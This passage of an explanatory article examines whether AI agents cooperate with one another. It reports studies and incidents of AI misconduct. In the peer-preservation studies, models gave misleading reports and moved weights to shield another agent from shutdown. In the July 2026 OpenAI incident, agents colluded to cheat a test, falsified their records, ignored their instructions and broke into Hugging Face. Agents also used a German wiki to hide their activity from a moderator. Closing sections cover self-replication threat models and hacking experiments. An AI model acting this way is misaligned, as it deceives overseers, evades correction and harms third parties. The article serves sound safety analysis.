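Copying might also favour shared goals over time. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers software that imitates human brains closely enough to replace human workers in almost every job. Owners could copy it cheaply, and the copies would then diverge and interact. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups to social insects.

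When copies care about their group, the group loses little if one is deleted, because the others remain and a saved version can replace it. The group can also save a copy that has proved loyal and skilled, and start every new worker from it. In a short encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attribute most of the advantages of such groups, called superorganisms, to how easily they can duplicate and preserve useful individuals. A rival group of self-interested members would have to spend more on supervision and incentives. Shulman saw a danger that superorganisms would override human values, but also a chance that they would help solve global coordination problems.

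Unlike Shulman's emulations, today's language models have developers who decide which weights to keep and copy, so an instance does not spread its weights by giving up its own task for another instance. Selection for self-sacrifice would have to come through training, for example if a developer rewarded agents for their team's results. Rewarding each agent for its own score would discourage it.

Instances of a model also diverge once they start work. One may have read a week of supplier complaints while another has been negotiating prices, and the two may have opposing clients. Even if two instances would reason alike, neither can easily check that the other is a copy. Any agent can claim to run on the same model, and sounding similar doesn't prove it. Even a true claim may not help much, because one line in an operator's prompt can make a model defect, as Pal and colleagues found in their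 experiments.

These objections are weaker when one operator gives many instances the same prompt, tools and task. Such copies are the most likely to act as a group. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions to help one another.

### Do models cooperate with players they are told are similar?

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models respond to similarity in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, as a score between 0% and 100%, and asked for a move ten times at each level. With no mention of similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

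Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated above a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, including 100%. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but in fewer as similarity rose further, which neither theory explains.

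The models' written reasoning often mentioned their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players. They seem to have cooperated to increase their own payoffs, so the results are not evidence that models care about similar models.

The models also had to guess what a score such as 60% meant. Most assumed that if the other player did not match their choice, it would defect. On that assumption, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is always worth 1, so with the standard payoffs the threshold is only 1/3. A few models assumed that the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did, which gives the threshold of 5/7. Two evidential reasoners could therefore make different choices at the same score of 60%.

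Irrelevant similarity scores were almost as effective as relevant ones at getting models to cooperate. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high levels when told that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the random scores, but cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A dishonest agent might therefore be able to win cooperation by inventing a score, and Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

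With real scores, cooperation depended heavily on which test produced them. When the researchers compared models' answers to difficult academic questions, the scores were so low that the models almost always defected. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, they mostly cooperated and achieved about 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection. The same models played in both cases, so whoever chooses the test can largely decide whether they cooperate.

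Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, although the theory does not predict a large drop. In the four firms' shared register, suppose that each other firm has probability b of following A's decision to contribute. An evidential reasoner contributes if b exceeds (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). This is the same formula as the patience threshold in the repeated game, so the register's threshold stays below 1/2 however many firms join.

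Newer models may be more inclined to cooperate with their copies. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. But more capable models may examine similarity scores more critically, so their response to the same experiment is hard to predict.

### Telling models that they face themselves

A model's name is weaker evidence than a similarity score, because it doesn't show that the other player will decide in the same way. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested the effect of the name alone in a 20-round public goods game. Each model could contribute up to 10 points per round, and the multiplier was 1.6. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves.

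The second claim was a lie in the first two experiments, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Some models were also told to put collective welfare first, and others to maximise their own payoff. The table shows how much the average contribution of pairs with the same instructions changed when models believed they were playing themselves.

| Model | Collective, first wording | Collective, second wording | Selfish, first wording | Selfish, second wording |
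|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the first wording, models with selfish instructions became more generous and those with collective instructions became less generous. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have inferred that the other player was as capable as they were, which could make a cooperative player more wary.

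The second experiment casts doubt on any general explanation. The researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the rules and the other player's name every round. In the conditions shown here, the effect mostly vanished, and two of the selfish models now contributed less, though Long and Teplica consider the effect only slightly weaker. The constant reminders may have caused much of the original effect. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" and read the reminders as emphasising competition.

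In a third experiment, four instances of the same model actually played one another. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that it was playing itself, whereas earlier it had contributed slightly less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Because every group consisted of copies, whether or not the models were told, the experiment measures the effect of telling models that they face copies rather than the effect of being copies.

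These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the name may have been the wrong thing to vary. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), cited by Kundu and colleagues, found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

An operator has more reason to worry about cooperation if one model protects another from the operator. Potter and colleagues, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks such as grading another AI agent or managing the files containing its weights. The models could learn from documents in the simulation that doing the work faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The researchers never told the models to protect the other agent.

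All eight models protected another agent from shutdown in some trials. They gave misleading reports, interfered with the shutdown or moved the other agent's weights, in some conditions almost every time. Good past collaboration with the other agent made this more common, but it also happened when the agent had been uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse tasks involving the shutdown openly and called the shutdown unethical.

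The prompts may have provoked this behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models' resistance to their own shutdown almost disappeared once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The scenarios were still artificial, with a fictional company and a written record of how well the two agents had worked together.

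*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect for most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so.

The replication also changed the scenario so that a low grade would get a human employee fired. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest difference. Before the replication, Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who was not involved in the original study, had called the idea of model solidarity "a bit too anthropomorphic" (*AI models lie, cheat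 and steal to protect other models*, 2026). Potter's team suggested other possible causes of the protective behaviour, including role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

Researchers could test whether a model protects its own copies more than another company's model by keeping the record of past collaboration the same and changing only which model the other agent runs on. Comparing AI agents with human employees does not answer this question. The answer would matter to an operator that uses one instance to review another's work. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer would help if models favour their own copies, but would make little difference if they are reluctant to give any colleague a grade that ends its job.

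## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents began working together without permission?

In the peer-preservation study, models protected other agents in scenarios that researchers had written, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI began helping one another in a situation nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and spent several days trying to cheat the test together. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

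Most of what is known comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. Working at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI's own technical report gives more detail on the security breach and how the company had trained the models.

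OpenAI had started all of these agents, so none were unauthorised copies, and only their cooperation lacked permission. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Sol agents made up about 10% of those on the message board (122 of 1,196 transcripts), so they may have been less likely to join the attack, but the 5% figure is only an estimate.

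### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898, or 22%, that no model had ever solved.

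From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all shared. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had given up on an honest solution to its task left a message in the service asking for ideas. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

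By 13 July, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board. The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those in the test. The case therefore shows a lot about what agents did once they had a hopeless task, plenty of time and a way to reach each other, but not how often agents in general would behave like this.

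The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. After reading a research paper about the test, most concluded that submitting the flag wouldn't be enough, because a scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record already showed a flag obtained the wrong way. For the next two days, most of their joint work went into making a false solution look genuine. They tried to swap in easier versions of the test programs, falsify their own records and interfere with the scoring.

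As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents feared, so an agent that submitted the flag would have passed. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check. Believing in it put them off the simplest way of cheating, but led them to try a more ambitious one rather than return to honest work.

The main coordinator was an agent that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes on everything the group had tried. The coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

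The agents turned to Hugging Face in search of private data that might reveal how the scorer worked. One found login credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them on 10 July. Early the next day, agents found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part, though some only briefly. The agents eventually ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

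Most of the agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had not found the general cheat they were looking for.

### Why there was little free-riding

An agent could have worked on its own task and left the general cheat to others, or persuaded others to work on its task instead of theirs. A few agents did stick to their own tasks, and most preferred work that would help them too, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind. They may have missed some, because none of their twelve systematic searches of the transcripts looked for it specifically.

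The theory doesn't predict much free-riding here anyway, because the incentives were unlike those in the public goods game. An agent with an impossible task gained nothing from honest work, so it gave up almost nothing by contributing to the group. A general cheat would also have helped every agent, including those that had worked on it, and one agent could have used it without leaving less for the others.

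Agents don't always share information, even when they lose nothing by sharing it, as the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment showed. But OpenAI's agents shared freely even though nobody had given them a group goal. The internal model's training may explain the difference, because it was partly meant to improve collaboration between agents.

The message board also gave the agents two things that Axelrod's theory requires and that instances of a language model often lack. Most agents kept a single name, so others could recognise them, and messages remained after an agent's run ended. Few agents struck explicit bargains, though one offered to help protect another's work if the other did the same. Many others passed on their notes just as their runs were ending, when nobody could repay them. A self-interested player in a repeated game would have no reason to do this in the last round.

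### Agents that risked their own task

To learn how the test worked, the group needed some agents to try things that could end their own runs. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk. In an early case, an agent agreed to try to force a restart of its own environment and report the result. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

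The volunteers knew what they were risking. One agent received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A third agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". In its reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but concluded that fairness required it to keep its promise, though the investigators aren't certain that it did.

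It's tempting to see strong altruism in these cases, but a small concern for others would be enough. Suppose that an experiment will end the volunteer's run. It has a 10% chance of producing a discovery that would raise the chances of 200 other agents by five percentage points each. The expected gain to the others is

0.1 × 200 × 0.05 = 1 extra pass

An agent does better by volunteering if the weight it gives another agent's pass, relative to its own, is greater than its probability of passing its own task. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing needs a weight above 0.02, while one with a 90% chance needs a weight above 0.9. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation required a weight above 2/3.

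The few decisions that Wijk and colleagues describe in detail fit this pattern. One agent thought of leaving a script behind to report on the scorer after a run had ended, but it deleted its own script minutes before submitting because it thought its flag would probably pass and didn't want to put it at risk. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, but only after others had pressed it and it had judged its own prospects to be "maybe already near zero".

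That judgement was probably wrong. Since nobody was checking for poisoned agents, these volunteers may have given up runs they could have passed by submitting the flag.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents were using the same machines and some got in each other's way, so the group developed rules to prevent this. An agent could claim a job, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or veto a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner, B, was not responding. A teammate, D, had a backup but hesitated to upload it because the team had agreed that only one agent would write there. D looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

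Other agents followed the rules only superficially or broke them. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when none did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, called the culprit reckless or malign, and decided to reverse the change and post a veto. A third noticed that many agents were violating a hold but decided to respect it.

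In theory, a group like this needs a way to punish violations, such as refusing to help the offender. Wijk and colleagues describe complaints and counter-orders, but no case of agents excluding anyone. The rules may have held up as well as they did because most agents had little to gain by breaking them. The group also worked together for only about four days, so the rules were not tested for long.

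A bigger weakness was that any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off something it had not intended. About half an hour later, one of that day's coordinators began signing its messages with a cryptographic key, so others could check that they all came from the same sender. Within three hours, 19 agents had published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. Agents that later found the board copied the practice.

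Signatures made it harder to impersonate a trusted agent, but they didn't show whether the signer was trustworthy. An agent could also abandon its name and start again with a new key. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### One refusal and no warnings to humans

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only one agent that refused outright, after deciding that another agent's activity was malicious. Another agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using the credentials it had no right to use.

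The agents did decide against one step. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. The first agent complied and recorded the veto as coming from 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials for the group. If so, that agent objected to emailing a stranger but had no comparable objection to breaking into a company's computers.

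None of the agents warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. One reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to make a report, though they didn't look for one.

Some agents raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service. It noted that nothing on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, and took this as permission. By this point, at least some agents were following the group's rules instead of OpenAI's.

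### Cooperation with each other, defection from OpenAI

OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular weaknesses. A faked pass would have misled OpenAI, while an honest report that a task was impossible would have revealed a fault in the test. The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness, but they discussed these instructions at length and worked hard to get round them. In cooperating with each other, they were also defecting from their operator.

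Collusion is a more precise term than defection, because a defector gains by defecting and it's not clear that any of these agents gained. Many would have done better by submitting the flag on the first evening. The harm to others is much clearer. OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its research systems and stopped using the internal model, and Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered a serious breach.

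The agents' teamwork also made the harm worse. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even in a much longer run, though they would need further experiments to be sure. Keeping agents apart limits what any one of them can do if it misbehaves. Like the AI safety proposals Hammond and colleagues describe, this safeguard relied on the models not cooperating.

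### Why did the agents help one another?

The investigators had an AI model list the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not check the results carefully, so the numbers are rough.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
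| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The desire to pass best explains the cheating. OpenAI found that the internal model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. But the desire to pass can't easily explain why an agent would end its own run to benefit others.

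Training in collaboration is a better explanation. OpenAI trains its leading models to share work with other agents through an official tool. During training, some agents also began to use improvised channels, even when the tool was not available, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, unauthorised communication remained about equally common throughout, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

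The internal model may have learned to look for message boards. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note the next day and began leaving their own. The internal model was in training while this earlier board existed. If it learned from that board, that would help explain how quickly its agents understood what they found in July, though OpenAI has not shown that the model would have behaved differently without that experience.

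Some agents may also have treated other agents' requests as if they were instructions. Agents are trained to do what they are told, and the board was full of orders. KAM1196A wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." This can't be the whole explanation, because KAM1196A then tried to delay, and other agents argued with their orders or vetoed proposals.

Some agents also wrote about helping their "peers" for its own sake. One wrote that helping another agent might not improve its own score but would be altruistic. But only 21 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned peers, the group or reciprocity, and such statements don't necessarily show what caused the behaviour. Concern for peers may also be how training in collaboration shows up in a model's reasoning, in which case the concern and the training aren't separate explanations.

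Most of the agents were instances of one model, and they often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately. But neither report compares how agents treated instances of their own model with how they treated instances of the other, so the case provides little evidence on whether copies favour one another.

Several of these causes probably worked together. Impossible tasks made the agents look for ways to cheat, their training made them treat other agents as a resource, and they took their next steps from requests on the board. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained to collaborate. If the version without collaboration training found the board but ignored it, that training would look like the main cause of the teamwork.

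### An earlier message board on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already used a public website in a similar way. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The activity had begun in May. The agents had turned parts of the wiki into a forum where they discussed how to complete technical tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* summarises the main findings from Reuters, which broke the story.

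When a moderator began removing pages in June, the agents created backups. One noticed that the moderator seemed to be working through the pages in alphabetical order, and told readers to go to a page whose name began with "ZZZ" if its own page disappeared.

The evidence linking the edits to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to the company, and much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (The Business Times, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and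 didn't belong in its report on the breach. It denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

Because the edits were on a public site, outsiders could study them without OpenAI's help. The edits make it harder to dismiss the July incident as the result of one flawed test. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly done so too. The wiki agents also tried to keep their channel open while a human was closing it, whereas the July agents rarely seemed to consider evading humans and focused mostly on automated checks.

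### How far to trust the July evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the last visit, they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The evidence on training therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand the incident.

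OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say their report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

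The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident, did most of the analysis. Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators warn that its summaries may have made the agents seem better coordinated and less deceptive than they were. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

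Agents also altered the record of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful changes would have been harder to spot.

The basic facts don't depend much on Sol's judgement, because people read many of the messages directly and Hugging Face confirmed the breach. The findings are weaker where Sol had to interpret long passages of reasoning, such as to infer the agents' motives, or find something rare, such as a second refusal or an attempt to alert a human.

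### Were the agents "rogue"?

News reports often call these agents rogue, as the headline of the Outlook Business article does. One objection is that the word suggests software escaping from sound controls, when the agents were poorly restricted software doing what its training had encouraged. OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, had rewarded similar cheating in training, and ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers. It also connected them to a service that let them reach each other.

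OpenAI also missed warnings. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in an earlier run of the same test were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Calling the agents rogue could shift the blame from the company to its product.

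OpenAI's follow-up tests give this objection some support. When the models ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its coding product, Codex, their tendency to break into systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Such a large drop would be surprising if the agents had developed a lasting hostility towards their operator. However, these were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and they measured break-ins, not cooperation.

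The incident went beyond an ordinary software fault. Unlike these agents, a program with badly set limits doesn't usually recognise that an action is forbidden, recruit hundreds of others to help with it and try to falsify the record. OpenAI calls the breach a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test, but also the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

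People disagree about the wiki in the same way. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the activity there a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who had read some of the messages, compared the agents to an underground network.

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The July agents fit this definition only in part, because OpenAI launched them and knew they were running but did not know they were working together. "Unauthorised cooperation" is a more accurate term, and it doesn't imply anything about the agents' motives or that OpenAI was blameless for failing to stop them.

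## Can an AI system run copies of itself against its operator's wishes?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running with OpenAI's permission, so OpenAI could in principle have ended the attack by stopping them. An operator can't stop a copy it doesn't know about or can't reach. In tests, language models have broken into poorly protected machines and set up working copies of AI models there, but researchers had told them to do this and had prepared the machines.

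In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's capability to copy itself from its propensity to try. Most experiments so far measure only capability. Evidence about propensity comes mainly from staged scenarios and from misbehaviour with aims other than self-replication.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

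*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists breaking in and breaking out as two of four kinds of rogue activity. Breaking in means gaining access to a computer system without permission, and breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment an agent is supposed to work in. Both have already happened, including in the Hugging Face attack.

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. They didn't have to break out of anything, because Irregular, the company testing them, had mistakenly given them internet access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another case, in which OpenAI told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the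 internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Neither kind of incident necessarily creates a copy. An agent that breaks out usually keeps running on the same hardware, because it sends commands outside without moving its weights. Stopping the instance ends its activity, although anything it has left on other machines may keep working.

Sourbut's other two kinds, full escape and insider infiltration, are still hypothetical but "perhaps nearby". A model that has fully escaped runs on hardware its operator doesn't control. To escape without help, it would have to transfer its own weights to such hardware, which researchers call self-exfiltration. An AI insider stays on the operator's systems and abuses its position there, for example by starting jobs that nobody approved. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which introduced the term "rogue deployment",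 similarly divides rogue deployments into external and internal ones.

### What a copy needs to survive outside

METR described how copies might spread outside their operator's systems in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The process has four stages:

1. Someone obtains the weights. The model might exfiltrate them, a thief might steal them, or the developer might have published them for anyone to download.
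2. The copy gets computing power, and money to pay for it if it doesn't steal it.
3. The copy sets up more copies.
4. The copies avoid shutdown by hosting companies, the police or the original developer.

Suppose each stage has an 80% chance of success once the earlier stages have succeeded. The chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If one stage has only a 10% chance, the total drops to 5%. A model can therefore be good at most of the stages and still unlikely to complete all four.

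A low success rate is less reassuring if many agents try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts might not be independent, because instances of one model would probably make the same mistakes against the same defence. The number of attempts also depends on how inclined instances are to try. If one instance in 10,000 tries to escape and 41% of attempts succeed, a million instances would produce about 41 escaped copies.

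### When a population of copies grows

An escaped copy that rents its hardware has to earn more than the hardware costs, or it will stop running when its money runs out. To multiply, it must also save enough to start another copy before someone shuts it down. The daily growth rate is approximately

(earnings − running costs) / cost of starting a copy − share of copies shut down

Suppose a copy earns $60 a day, spends $50 on computing and needs $200 to start another copy. It can afford a new copy every 20 days, so the population grows by 5% a day before losses. If hosting companies and the police shut down 3% of copies a day, growth falls to 2% a day, and the population doubles in about 35 days. The table shows how much this result changes when the invented numbers change.

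| Daily earnings per copy | Copies shut down per day | Daily change in number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 3% | +2% |
| $55 | 3% | −0.5% |
| $60 | 7% | −2% |

In the second row, each copy still makes a profit, but too slowly to replace lost copies. Earnings might also fall as the population grows, because the copies would compete for the same work or victims.

Copies that steal computing power don't have to pay for it, so their growth depends on how quickly they can break into suitable machines and how quickly the owners notice.

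Eliminating an established population of AI copies would be difficult because, as Air and colleagues point out, defenders have to disable every copy. If they have a 99% chance of finding each of 500 copies, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding them all is less than 1%. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. However, a few surviving copies with little money and hardware might not do much harm unless the population can grow again.

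### Tests of separate skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published RepliBench, an early set of tests, in 2025. Its tasks cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, setting up a model on new hardware and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

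Allowing ten tries greatly raises the chance of success. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But if it gets only one try at each of four stages, with a 7% chance at each, it will complete all four about once in 40,000 attempts. A real agent could repeat some failed steps, such as installing software, but a failed theft might alert the operator.

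AISI later reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%. But a model with a 60% chance of success at each stage would still have only a 13% chance of completing four in a row. Testing skills separately also can't show whether a model will lose track of its plan between stages, so researchers have to run the whole sequence to find out.

### Copying with the door open

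In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems could already replicate themselves. According to Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 70% of trials. This result made it hard to argue that small models anyone can download could not do the copying itself.

The objection to the experiment is that the researchers gave the agent direct access to the machine that would hold the copy. The agent didn't have to break into anything or steal its weights from a company that was trying to protect them, so its task was closer to installing software than to escaping.

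### Breaking in and copying in one attempt

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research removed part of this help. They gave an agent a single prompt, and no human helped it after that. The prompt told it to break into a server, find login details and install a working copy of a model there. The copy had to include the weights and the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

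The table gives results for the first target. The last column excludes runs in which the model refused, so it measures ability rather than willingness.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
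| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. This shows they could install a copy of a model, but not that they could obtain their own weights.

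The results for Qwen3.5-122B also show how failures compound over several steps. It gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse. It then handed over to a second agent, which found the model files in only 40% of those cases. When the second agent found the files, three-quarters of the runs ended with a working copy, which gives the 19% in the table (0.64 × 0.40 × 0.75).

Claude's success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Claude and GPT are harder to compare with Qwen because the Qwen models used different agent software and split the job between two agents.

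Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make more copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second step of the chain and 6% of the time at the third. With one attempt at each of the three steps, it would complete the chain about once in a thousand tries.

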